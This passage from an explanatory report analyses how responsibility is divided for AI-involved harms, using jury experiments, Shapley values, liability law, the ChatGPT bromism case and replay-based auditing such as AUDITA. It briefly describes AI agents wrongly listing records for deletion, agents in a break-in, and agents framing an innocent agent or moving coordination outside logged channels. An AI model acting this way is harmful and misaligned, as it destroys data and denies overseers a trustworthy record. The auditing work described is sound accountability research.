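The fourth experiment added the developer, who had either ignored alarming safety tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, although the developer was far from the harm. When the AI had chosen the means, mentioning the developer significantly lowered the human user's causality rating but left the AI's largely unchanged. The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen the means, participants rated the tool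 78 for causality, the model 69 and the human 25, about half the human's rating when the AI was a single system.

Naming one more party changed the ratings of the others, even though the user had done the same thing. This matters for lawyers on both sides. Listing possible contributors before judging them could change an investigator's judgment in the same way.

The rows where the AI gives the order come closest to a chatbot case, and even there participants saw the AI as a cause, rating it 56, when it had specified the crime. But the stories left out most of what makes real cases hard. The human was not ill, young, lonely or misinformed, nobody died, and the narrator stated as fact what each party had done. These experiments did not test whether participants would rate a chatbot higher after months of conversation with a distressed teenager. California's substantial-factor instruction relies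 on what a reasonable person would think, so a juror who instinctively gives most of the causality to whoever chose last can decide the verdict that way.

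## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

A juror who decides that a chatbot, its user and a missing safeguard all contributed to a harm may still have to assign each a numerical share of it. The facts determine whether each one contributed, but the size of its share also depends on the rule for dividing the harm, and two rules can give different shares from the same facts.

Some harms can be divided by which contributor caused each part. If an AI agent deletes 300 files and an employee deletes 100 others, the agent accounts for three quarters of the lost files. But a death or the loss of a single database can't be divided this way.

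### Counting the changes needed

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures how close a factor came to being decisive. A factor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on that factor. Something that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so the degree is 1/6.

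Suppose a company keeps a list of files to delete, and a program erases everything on the list at midnight. An AI agent that the company rents from a developer wrongly adds the customer records. The agent's entries are not checked, so this alone is enough to destroy the records. That evening an employee wrongly adds the same records. An automatic check would have rejected the employee's entry, but the company had switched the check off.

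No single change would have saved the records. If the employee had not listed them, the agent's entry would have been decisive, so *k* is 1 and the agent's degree is 1/2. If the agent had not listed them, the employee's entry and the missing check would each have been decisive, so each also gets 1/2. All three factors get the same degree, although the agent's entry was enough to destroy the records by itself and the employee's entry was enough only because the check was missing.

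### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, was designed for dividing the gains of cooperation. To apply it to a harm, start with none of the factors present, add them one at a time, and note how much harm each one adds. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

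The sum covers every set *S* of factors that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of factors in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the harm that would occur if only those factors were present. For the deleted records, *v* is 1 if the records are lost and 0 if they are not.

| Order of adding the factors | Factor that brings about the loss |
|---|---|
| Agent, employee, missing check | Agent |
| Agent, missing check, employee | Agent |
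| Employee, agent, missing check | Agent |
| Missing check, agent, employee | Agent |
| Employee, missing check, agent | Missing check |
| Missing check, employee, agent | Employee |

The agent brings about the loss in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The employee and the missing check get 1/6 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses a three-party case of the same form to criticise the degree of responsibility. Saving the records would have taken two changes, one of which had to be to the agent's entry, but the degree of responsibility ignores this.

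The methods also disagree when every factor is necessary. If the agent had not listed the records, the loss would have required both the employee's entry and the missing check. Each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. If the loss had also required a failed backup, all three degrees would be 1, but the Shapley shares would fall to 1/3 because they must add up to the whole harm. Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, so they are unsuitable for dividing the cost of a harm. They are useful for finding weak points, because a degree of 1 means that changing that factor alone would have prevented the harm.

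Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the main argument for the Shapley value. They hold that the shares should add up to the group's blame, that a party's share should not depend on its name, and that if a party adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, its share should be at least as large in the first. A 1985 theorem shows that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the blame can be divided at all. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient supplies a definite fraction of it.

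### Who counts as one party

The employee and the missing check both belong to the company. If the company counts as one contributor, the records are lost whenever either the agent or the company goes wrong, and the Shapley value gives them half each. The agent's share drops from 2/3 to 1/2, although the facts are the same. If the company sued the developer, each side would want the grouping that reduced its own share, which for the developer means treating the company as one party and for the company means listing its two mistakes separately.

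The degree of responsibility has a similar weakness. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern describes two voters who back the winner, one controlling eight votes and the other three. If neither may split their votes, the smaller voter is not a cause of the victory and has a degree of 0. If both may, the smaller voter's degree is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if that voter had one vote and the other had a thousand. Halpern calls the definition "naive" and suggests adding weights.

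Chockler and Halpern also propose a weighted formula, but their example doesn't work. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999, collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, then use weights to assign more responsibility to the person who dumped more. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both degrees are 1 under their own definition and under the weighted formula. The weighted formula gives 0.9 and 0.1 only if each load alone would have broken the porch.

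### Harms that come in amounts

The Shapley value can also divide a quantity. *Causality and Association* (2007) cites population studies in which the relative risk of lung cancer was about 6 for asbestos, 11 for smoking and 51 for both together. Of every 51 cancers among people with both exposures, roughly 1 would have happened without either. Asbestos alone would have added 5 and smoking alone 10, and the other 35 occur only because the two exposures combine. The Shapley value splits those 35 evenly, so asbestos gets 22.5 of the 50 extra cancers (45 percent) and smoking gets 27.5 (55 percent). Dividing the 50 in proportion to the separate effects would give asbestos a third. The studies can't show which division is right, because they measure the combined effect and not each exposure's share of it.

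Harms that occur in sequence are easier to divide. Suppose a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, causing losses of $60,000. At the hospital, a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong reading of the X-ray, and the losses rise to $100,000. The driver alone caused the first $60,000, but the other $40,000 would not have occurred without both the driver and the hospital. The Shapley value splits that $40,000 evenly, so the driver owes $80,000 and the hospital $20,000.

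Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that American law does much the same. Under the Restatement, courts first divide the harm by causation as far as they can, then divide the rest by responsibility. They show that this matches a *weighted* Shapley value, which divides shared harm according to weights instead of evenly. If the doctor was three times as careless as the driver, the hospital would owe $30,000 of the shared $40,000. The weights come from a judgement of fault, and no study of causes can supply them.

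### How courts turn shares into money

Under *comparative fault*, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the victim's own percentage reduces the compensation. A victim who is 20 percent at fault for a $100,000 injury can recover $80,000. Under the older rule of *contributory negligence*, a victim who was at fault at all recovers nothing. Many American states use a compromise that reduces compensation in the same way as comparative fault but cuts it off once the victim's fault reaches 50 or 51 percent.

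Another set of rules determines how much the victim can collect from each defendant. Suppose a jury sets damages at $100,000 and finds the victim 1 percent at fault, a rich company 1 percent and a penniless user 98 percent. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim gets $1,000 from the company and probably nothing from the user. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect $99,000 from the company, which can then try to recover the user's share from the user.

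Both approaches already apply to AI. The EU's new product liability directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. In certain discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault.

### One possessor among thousands

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a harm that thousands of people caused together. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of them of a woman known in court as Amy, whose uncle had abused her as a child. She put her losses at nearly $3.4 million, mostly lost earnings and the cost of therapy. Much of the damage came from knowing that strangers were still trading the images.

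The trial court awarded the victim nothing from Paroline because the government could not show which of her losses he had caused. According to Prison Legal News' *Supreme Court Vacates $3.4 Million Child Porn Restitution*, the appeals court then ordered him to pay the full amount. The Supreme Court rejected both rulings by five votes to four. It told judges to set an amount that fits the defendant's "relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's losses.

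Amy would have suffered almost the same losses without Paroline, so a strict but-for test would have cleared him and every other possessor. The Supreme Court had insisted on that test in *Burrage* three months earlier, but in *Paroline* it accepted that he was one part of the trade that caused her losses. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2014) notes that the court gave no detailed guidance on calculating the amount of restitution. The court suggested that judges start from the losses due to continuing traffic in the images and then weigh the defendant's part, for example whether he had also distributed them. Justia Verdict's *The Supreme Court’s Approach to Restitution For Victims of Child Pornography Possession* (2014) calls the result splitting the baby.

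If the $3.4 million in losses is split equally among 1,000 possessors, each owes $3,400. But nobody knows how many possessors there are, and only those the police catch will pay. If judges assume 1,000 and the police catch 100, the victim receives a tenth of her losses. In 2018 Congress kept the relative-role test but set a minimum of $3,000 per defendant.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. While he was bent down looking for his phone, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

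In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The total compensation was therefore about $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its share. Under joint and several liability, it could have had to pay the full $129 million.

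The jury's 33 percent is hard to read as a measure of causation. The crash probably required both a driver who wasn't looking and a system that kept going anyway. If so, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. A split of one third to two thirds makes sense only as a judgement that McGee was about twice as much at fault. In the similar Tempe case, accident investigators named the distracted operator in the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, without assigning percentages.

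Punitive damages then left the percentage with little effect on the total. Tesla was assigned a third of the responsibility but faces damages of $243 million, nearly twice the whole loss. The judge refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn it or to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. Tesla has been settling other Autopilot cases before trial, so juries have had few chances to set percentages comparable to this one.

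### When the AI system drops off the list

Jurors can't assign fault to an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the fault they would otherwise give the system. They gave 199 Americans two stories each about harms involving generative AI. The four stories concerned a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed an attention check on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the system some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

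If a company is responsible for its AI system as it is for an employee, the system's share should pass to the company. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73 percent), some of that share went to the victim or the user instead. Scaling up the remaining shares in proportion explains much of this, since it raises all of them. But in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent), the victim or user received more than proportional scaling would give them.

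| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three participants' first answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| The company takes the system's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional scaling | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| What one of the three then answered | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

In the last row, the victim's share of fault more than doubles, and the company's share is smaller than it was before the system's share was redistributed.

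The last stage tested *liability cliffs*, the points where a small change in a percentage changes who pays what. Some participants learned a rule with a cliff, such as the one that pays a victim nothing at 50 percent fault, while others learned only gradual rules. A calculator converted their percentages to dollars. The cliff group moved a finding across the cliff in 10 of 258 answers (3.9 percent), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) in the other group. With all four rules pooled, findings that favoured the victim were 3.9 percentage points more common (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a significant effect.

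The few who moved a share of fault across the threshold rarely gave the money as their reason. One cut a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, which restored the victim's compensation, but repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 percent, exactly enough to make it liable for everything, after assuming a promise about data safety that the story never mentioned.

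These results are weak evidence that fault cutoffs do not affect verdicts. For the rule that pays nothing to a victim with any fault, only 23 percent of answers were in the range that the researchers had chosen in advance as close enough to the cutoff that someone might be tempted to adjust them. Participants also decided alone and had no injured person in front of them. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of real verdicts, in which juries in states that deny payment to victims with 51 percent or more of the fault were less likely than other juries to put a victim's fault above 50 percent.

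They propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would protect a victim when fault shifts from the company to a user who can't pay. It wouldn't help when fault shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. A company found even 1 percent at fault could also have to pay the whole award, so lawyers would fight over whether the company was at fault at all and care much less about its exact share.

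### Several hundred agents

Several hundred AI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and few of them may have been individually decisive. The two formulas treat such a case very differently. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 identical agents take part when a smaller number would have been enough.

| Agents needed | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley share of each |
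|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/500 | 1/500 |
| 50 | 1/451 | 1/500 |
| 499 | 1/2 | 1/500 |
| 500 | 1 | 1/500 |

The Shapley share is the same whether the break-in needed every agent or only one. The degree of responsibility distinguishes those cases, but it is tiny whenever many more agents took part than were needed. An investigator who looked only at individual degrees could conclude that none of the 500 agents that broke in mattered much. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) describes this kind of gap, where a group is responsible but no member is, and warns that holding everyone responsible leads to the opposite mistake.

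Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a hundred fishermen who all overfish a lake when ten would have been enough to kill off the fish. Each expects the others to overfish anyway, so each has almost no blame individually, yet the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern first judge the group's blame by how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate on something better, then divide that blame among them using the Shapley value. The group's blame is small if the fishermen had no common language and large if they could easily have agreed on a limit.

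When a single company runs all the agents, there is a case for holding the company responsible, since it can limit all of them at once. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws a parallel with corporate law, which holds the firm liable as one legal entity rather than its individual employees. Dividing the harm among the agents would then only help identify which ones to fix. The parallel is less helpful when the agents belong to hundreds of different users. A court would then face much the same problem as in *Paroline*, though it might at least be able to count the participants.

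Shares are also harder to calculate when the agents did different things, because the general Shapley formula needs a value for every possible group of agents, and 500 agents can form more than 10^150 groups. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut for harms that spread along known paths from one party to the next, and its weights equal the Shapley value of a related game. Investigators still have to establish those paths, and whether they can depends on what the agents' logs recorded.

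### What a percentage can mean

"The AI system was 25 percent responsible" could be a statement about the probability that the system caused the harm. In the English case *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a boy fell from a tree, and a hospital took five days to diagnose his hip injury. The trial judge found a 75 percent chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him 25 percent of his damages. The House of Lords overturned the award because the hospital's delay probably hadn't caused the disability. The 25 percent was the chance that prompt treatment would have prevented the disability, not the share of the disability that the hospital had caused. In a 2022 introduction to Ferey and Dehez's paper, Bruno Deffains similarly notes that if one of two defendants caused a loss of 100 and a court charges each of them 50, both payments are wrong.

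A contributor's percentage also doesn't predict how much harm would have been avoided without it. The agent that listed the customer records has a Shapley share of two thirds, but removing it would have saved none of them. Percentages from different cases aren't comparable either. Owens-Illinois got 1.2 percent in *Rutherford*, where the jury could divide the fault among many asbestos companies, while Tesla got 33 percent in a case with one other party to share the fault.

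Percentages can settle how much each party pays, provided that everyone knows which parties were included and whether the percentages reflect causation, fault or both. An investigator who doesn't need to divide costs can instead record which changes, alone or together, would have prevented the harm. In the customer records case, correcting the agent's entry and either stopping the employee's entry or switching the check back on would have prevented it.

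## Judging a chain link by link from logs and replays

Dividing a harm into shares assumes that every party contributed to it. People usually dispute this when an AI system's output was one step among many and some of the evidence is missing. No profession has a ready-made method for such cases, but existing methods contain most of the parts needed to build one. Accident investigators test whether a factor was present separately from whether it had any effect. Drug-safety reviewers look for other possible causes and check what happens when the exposure stops. Courts decide beforehand how much proof they need.

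The procedure below combines these parts, but it is not an established standard. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has measured how often two people using it would agree.

1. Write down the harm, the decision that the finding will serve, and the threshold of proof that suits that decision.
2. Draw the chain backwards from the harm to the output, with a separate link for every step that could have gone differently.
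3. At each link, ask whether the step happened, whether it influenced the next step, and what else could explain the next step.
4. Give each link a range of probability, assuming that the earlier steps took place.
5. Report the weakest link, and compare the range for the whole chain with the threshold.

Because each range assumes the earlier steps, the investigator can multiply them to get the range for the whole chain.

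A link is strong if even the lowest reasonable estimate is at least 90 percent, moderate if the lowest is at least 66 percent, and weak if it is below that. If even the highest estimate is under 10 percent, the link is broken. A log showing that the chatbot never mentioned the dangerous substance breaks a link, while a missing log only weakens it. The Naranjo scale's "possible" category does not distinguish these two cases. Sidhu and colleagues propose that people filing incident reports mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and an investigator can do the same for the evidence behind each range of estimates.

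### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to a hospital afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and his doctors held him under a psychiatric order. He later told them that, after consulting ChatGPT, he had eaten sodium bromide instead of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months.

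The chain runs from a reply that named bromide, to his decision to eat it, to three months of eating it, to the psychosis. An assessor working backwards starts with the medical evidence.

His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal (7.3). The doctors suspected bromide because his chloride reading was impossibly high, and the usual laboratory electrode also reacts to bromide and registers it as chloride. Subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium normally leaves a small positive number, but his results gave 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. Normal results for salicylate (the substance in aspirin) and blood fats made other explanations for the false reading unlikely. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) describes another patient with the same pattern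 and bromide levels of 1,100 and 1,600. The European Food Safety Authority's review, *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, also lists effects on the nervous system among the harms of high intake.

His psychosis receded over three weeks as the readings returned to normal. He was taking an antipsychotic, which could explain the improvement, but he stopped it before discharge and was still well two weeks later. He also had a vitamin B12 deficiency, which can cause psychosis by itself. Because nobody gave him bromide again, it would score at most 8 on the Naranjo scale, which makes it only a "probable" cause. Given his blood bromide level, a fair estimate of the probability that bromide caused the psychosis is 95 percent or more.

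The next question is whether the bromide came from his decision. Recent poisonings have also come from supplements, sedatives and a cough medicine, and Rayamajhi and colleagues' patient had no clear history of exposure. Bromide spreads through about 20 litres of body fluid, and the body clears half of it in about 12 days. Keeping the level at 1,700 mg/L would therefore take roughly 2.5 grams of sodium bromide a day, or somewhat less on a diet low in chloride, which slows the clearance. People use about that much to salt their food, and a trace contaminant would supply much less. This calculation and his own account make this link strong too.

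The reply's influence on his decision is much less certain. The evidence is what he told the doctors after days of psychosis. By that account, he had read about the harms of table salt and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He already kept to a very restrictive diet and distilled his own water. ChatGPT therefore doesn't seem to have given him the idea of avoiding chloride, but it may have suggested the substitute.

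Few people think of sodium bromide as a food, and he had found nothing in his reading about replacing chloride, so the suggestion plausibly came from the chatbot. But anyone who remembers some chemistry knows that bromide resembles chloride. He may have thought of it himself and asked ChatGPT only to check. The reply would then have strengthened a plan he already had, and the question would be whether a clear warning would have stopped a man who was willing to experiment on himself. The date he ordered the sodium bromide would help a great deal, because an order placed before he consulted ChatGPT would break this link.

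The doctors had no access to his conversation and write that they will never know for certain what ChatGPT told him. They think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Al-Sibai, in *Man Follows ChatGPT’s Advice and Poisons Himself*, reports that the news site 404 Media asked ChatGPT the same thing and also got bromide without a warning, although the reply did include a request for more context.

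These tests make it plausible that ChatGPT's reply to the man named bromide, but they don't support the stronger claim that it recommended eating bromide. The doctors wrote that he had learned from ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT's salt-free diet* treats that clause as the doctors' speculation, while Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) treats it as something he read and disregarded. If the reply did mention cleaning, he applied a remark about cleaning to his diet, and ChatGPT had less influence on his decision, which weakens the case against it.

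The ranges below are judgements, and another assessor would choose somewhat different ones.

| Link | Best evidence | Main rival explanation | Range | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT named bromide as a replacement for chloride without warning against eating it | His account; similar replies to others | He misremembered, or the reply limited it to cleaning | 60–95% | Weak |
| The reply influenced his decision to eat it | His account | He had already thought of it | 40–85% | Weak |
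| His decision put the bromide in his body | Blood level; his account | Medicines or supplements | 95–99% | Strong |
| The bromide made him psychotic | Blood level; recovery | Vitamin deficiency | 95–99% | Strong |

The two medical links have a combined probability of 90 to 98 percent. Adding the two links that involve ChatGPT lowers the probability of the whole chain to between 22 and 79 percent, and the weakest link is the reply's influence on his decision. A monitoring system with a threshold of 5 percent should certainly record the case. It is unclear from the evidence whether the case meets a civil court's standard of more likely than not, and it falls short of the 66 percent that Australian investigators require.

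The doctors were careful to write only "influenced by" in their title. Others, who had no log either, have been less careful. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) states that the man acted "following advice from the AI chatbot", and the AI Incident Database's title for the incident says that ChatGPT "reportedly suggests" the substitute, "leading to" his hospitalisation. A reader could easily think the claim about the chatbot is as certain as the blood test.

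OpenAI's response doesn't help with the weak links. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms under which users shouldn't treat the output as their only source. Those terms may affect who has to pay, but they don't change what the reply contained or whether he followed it.

Ms. A's case has the opposite weakness. Pierre and colleagues could quote the chatbot's messages to her, so the output is certain, but the link from those messages to her psychosis is doubtful.

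### Replaying the question

In a replay, an investigator reruns a model on the recorded input, or on an altered version of it, to see what the model would have produced. The doctors' question to GPT-3.5 was a very small replay. Because a chatbot's replies are partly random, one answer is weak evidence of how often the model would give it. In a useful replay, the investigator asks the question many times in fresh conversations and counts the harmful answers by a rule fixed beforehand, such as "names bromide and doesn't warn against eating it".

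The table gives the range of true rates compatible with each result at 95 percent confidence. The single run is the doctors' result, and the other counts are invented.

| Runs | Harmful answers | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 20 | 5 | 9% to 49% |
| 200 | 46 | 17% to 30% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% to 1.8% |

A single replay that reproduces the harmful answer shows only that the system can give it. Even if 200 replays don't reproduce it, the true rate could still be more than 1 percent, which could mean thousands of harmful answers from a service with hundreds of millions of users.

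An assessor can then combine the estimated rate with the man's account, in the same way as the odds for a suspected drug. Suppose someone who received such an answer would report it 90 percent of the time, and someone who didn't would mistakenly report it 5 percent of the time. His account then multiplies the odds by 90 divided by 5, or 18. If the model gives the harmful answer in 23 percent of replays, the odds before his account are 23 to 77. Multiplying by 18 gives about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84 percent that he received it. With a rate of 1 percent the probability would be 15 percent, and with a rate of 60 percent it would be 96 percent.

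He may also have asked more than once. If each reply has a 23 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93 percent.

These figures mean something only if the replay reproduces the conditions of the original conversation. The investigator needs:

- the exact model version and its settings for randomness;
- the system prompt in force that day;
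- any notes about the user that the chatbot had saved from earlier conversations;
- everything that came before the question in the same conversation, including any web pages the chatbot had opened.

The bromide tests met almost none of these conditions. The doctors and 404 Media both asked a general question about replacing chloride. The man may have mentioned food, which would have given the model more reason to warn him, or he may have spent an hour explaining his theory about salt, and the model may have agreed with him. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none made the mistake (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). That is good news for people who ask today, but it isn't evidence about GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

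Ordinary users often can't find out which version of a model they used. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao through their public websites, which showed each model's product name but not its exact version. Someone who repeats a question a month later may be testing a changed model under the same name.

Replays can also compare the actual output with an alternative. If an investigator runs the same conversation another 200 times with a system prompt instruction to warn about eating industrial chemicals, and the number of harmful answers falls from 46 to 4, the instruction would have prevented about nine in ten of the harmful answers. This is strong evidence about the link from the developer's choices to the output, which is the link outsiders otherwise know least about.

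A replay can produce 200 other answers the man might have received, but it can't show what he would have done after reading them. Giving the answers to volunteers would show how often they persuade people in general, but few volunteers would resemble a man who distils his own water. Asking a language model to play the man would produce only that model's guess. The evidence for his decision has to come from records of his own life, such as purchases, messages and notes, and from what he told friends at the time.

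### When the next reader is a program

An AI agent's output often goes to another program instead of a person. An investigator can then rerun both the agent and the program that received its output, so replay can test the links that it cannot test in the bromide case.

Several methods from 2026 judge individual links by changing one step in a failed run. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps everything before the suspect step, replaces the step with a corrected version, and reruns the later steps. A language model writes several minimal corrections, and the step counts as responsible if correcting it changes the outcome. The system executes the later steps when it can, for example when they are Python code. Otherwise it predicts what they would have produced, which is a weaker test because the prediction may be wrong.

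*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same agent retake the step many times, rather than correcting it, and measures how the failure rate changes. Whether the step is corrected or retaken, the agent also redoes every later step, so a better outcome may have nothing to do with the step being tested. Shah's method includes a rule for locating the step that matters, but it was validated only on artificial cases with known answers.

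A failed run can also succeed on a second try with no correction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning the agent without any guidance repaired 6.9 percent of failures. One success after a correction therefore doesn't prove that the corrected step caused the failure. The investigator should run the corrected and uncorrected versions equally often and compare their success rates. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for a reporting standard under which anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should have run the alternative.

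### Signed records and AUDITA

All these methods assume that the logs are genuine. After an accident with money at stake, the parties who hold the logs have reasons to alter them. AUDITA, which Du and Chen built for groups of agents and robots, therefore starts with the logs themselves.

Every message between agents contains its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, its intended effect, and the author's digital signature. The system rejects commands that cite no earlier messages, and recipients acknowledge what they receive. At regular intervals, the system computes a single fingerprint from all the messages in the period, a code that would change if anyone altered a letter. The robot maker, software provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator can all hold the same fingerprint, so none of them can change the record without the others being able to detect it.

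After an accident, someone defines the harm as a condition that can be checked against the record, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. AUDITA traces the citations back from the harm, drops pre-empted commands and assigns each remaining command a degree of responsibility. Finally, it removes or alters the suspected command, runs the system again, and reports the command as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a margin *δ*, which the user sets in advance.

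If the models and software are fixed and the runs take place one at a time, replay is exact. This is stricter than switching off a model's randomness, because a server that handles several requests at once adds numbers in a different order, and the rounding can change a word. On a commercial service that the investigator doesn't control, AUDITA relies on repeated runs and a confidence rule. If *n* is the number of runs with and without the change, and *α* is the accepted chance of a false finding, it reports a cause only if

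observed fall in risk ≥ *δ* + 2 × √( ln(4/*α*) / (2*n*) )

With *α* at 5 percent and *δ* at 10 percentage points, the rule requires an observed fall of about 52 points with 50 runs of each version, 31 points with 200, and 19 with 1,000. The rule is deliberately cautious, so when there is little evidence it is more likely to miss a real cause than to blame an agent that wasn't one. AUDITA also reports how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones, because if the system behaves differently in replay, the test no longer examines the system that caused the accident.

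Du and Chen tested AUDITA on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems with planted faults. They scored each method by how far its allocation of responsibility was from the correct one, so a perfect score was 0.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names the culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| AUDITA, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

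The comparison favors AUDITA somewhat, because the "correct" allocation counts an agent as responsible only if it also broke a duty assigned to it beforehand, and AUDITA is built to apply the same standard. Without its duty rules, AUDITA's error rises to 0.408, no better than the error from changing one step at a time. In a test that varied the duties but not the causes, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70 percent of cases. On the smallest model, the Shapley value had a lower error than AUDITA (0.041 against 0.111).

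The tests do give good reason not to blame a single agent. In 138 of 145 harmful incidents, the agent that made the mistake and the agent that should have caught it both contributed. Du and Chen also simulated 300 robot accidents that no agent had caused. Language models blamed an agent every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "none", while AUDITA never did.

Signatures also protected the verdict against forgery. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, AUDITA blamed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts, but the same forgeries did not change the verdict on the signed record. Deleting entries can still make the verdict less precise. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause a collision, so each author has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If someone deletes one command, AUDITA can no longer rule out that the other was the only cause, so it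 reports a range from 1/2 to 1 for the other command's author and identifies whose message is missing.

AUDITA has three limits. First, an agent with a valid signature can behave so that an innocent agent actually becomes a cause. This worked in all 600 simulated attacks, although AUDITA never found the innocent agent in breach of a duty. Second, when Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination outside the recorded channel, AUDITA missed part of the responsibility but assigned no blame wrongly. Third, exact analysis takes roughly twice as long with each additional suspect, rising from about one second for eight suspects to a minute for fourteen. At that rate, thirty suspects would take about 47 days, so exact analysis of an attack by several hundred agents is not feasible.

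All the evidence comes from simulations, with no tests on physical robots or commercial systems. AUDITA also handles only harms that occur at a definite moment, which excludes a delusion that grows over months of conversation.

AUDITA identified the responsible agent in 40.8 percent of 184 logs of failed runs that nobody could rerun. Language models that simply read the logs identified it in 41 to 51 percent. Without replay, AUDITA's elaborate theory of causation gave it no advantage in finding the responsible agent.

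### Withdrawn models, deleted chats and privacy

Investigators can replay a model only while it exists. OpenAI has removed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from ChatGPT, so the public can no longer repeat the doctors' test in the product the man used. A provider that withdraws a model can still keep a copy, along with its system prompts and the dates they changed. It could then run an investigator's questions without publishing the model. Storage costs little compared with training, but a provider facing lawsuits has little reason to offer such tests.

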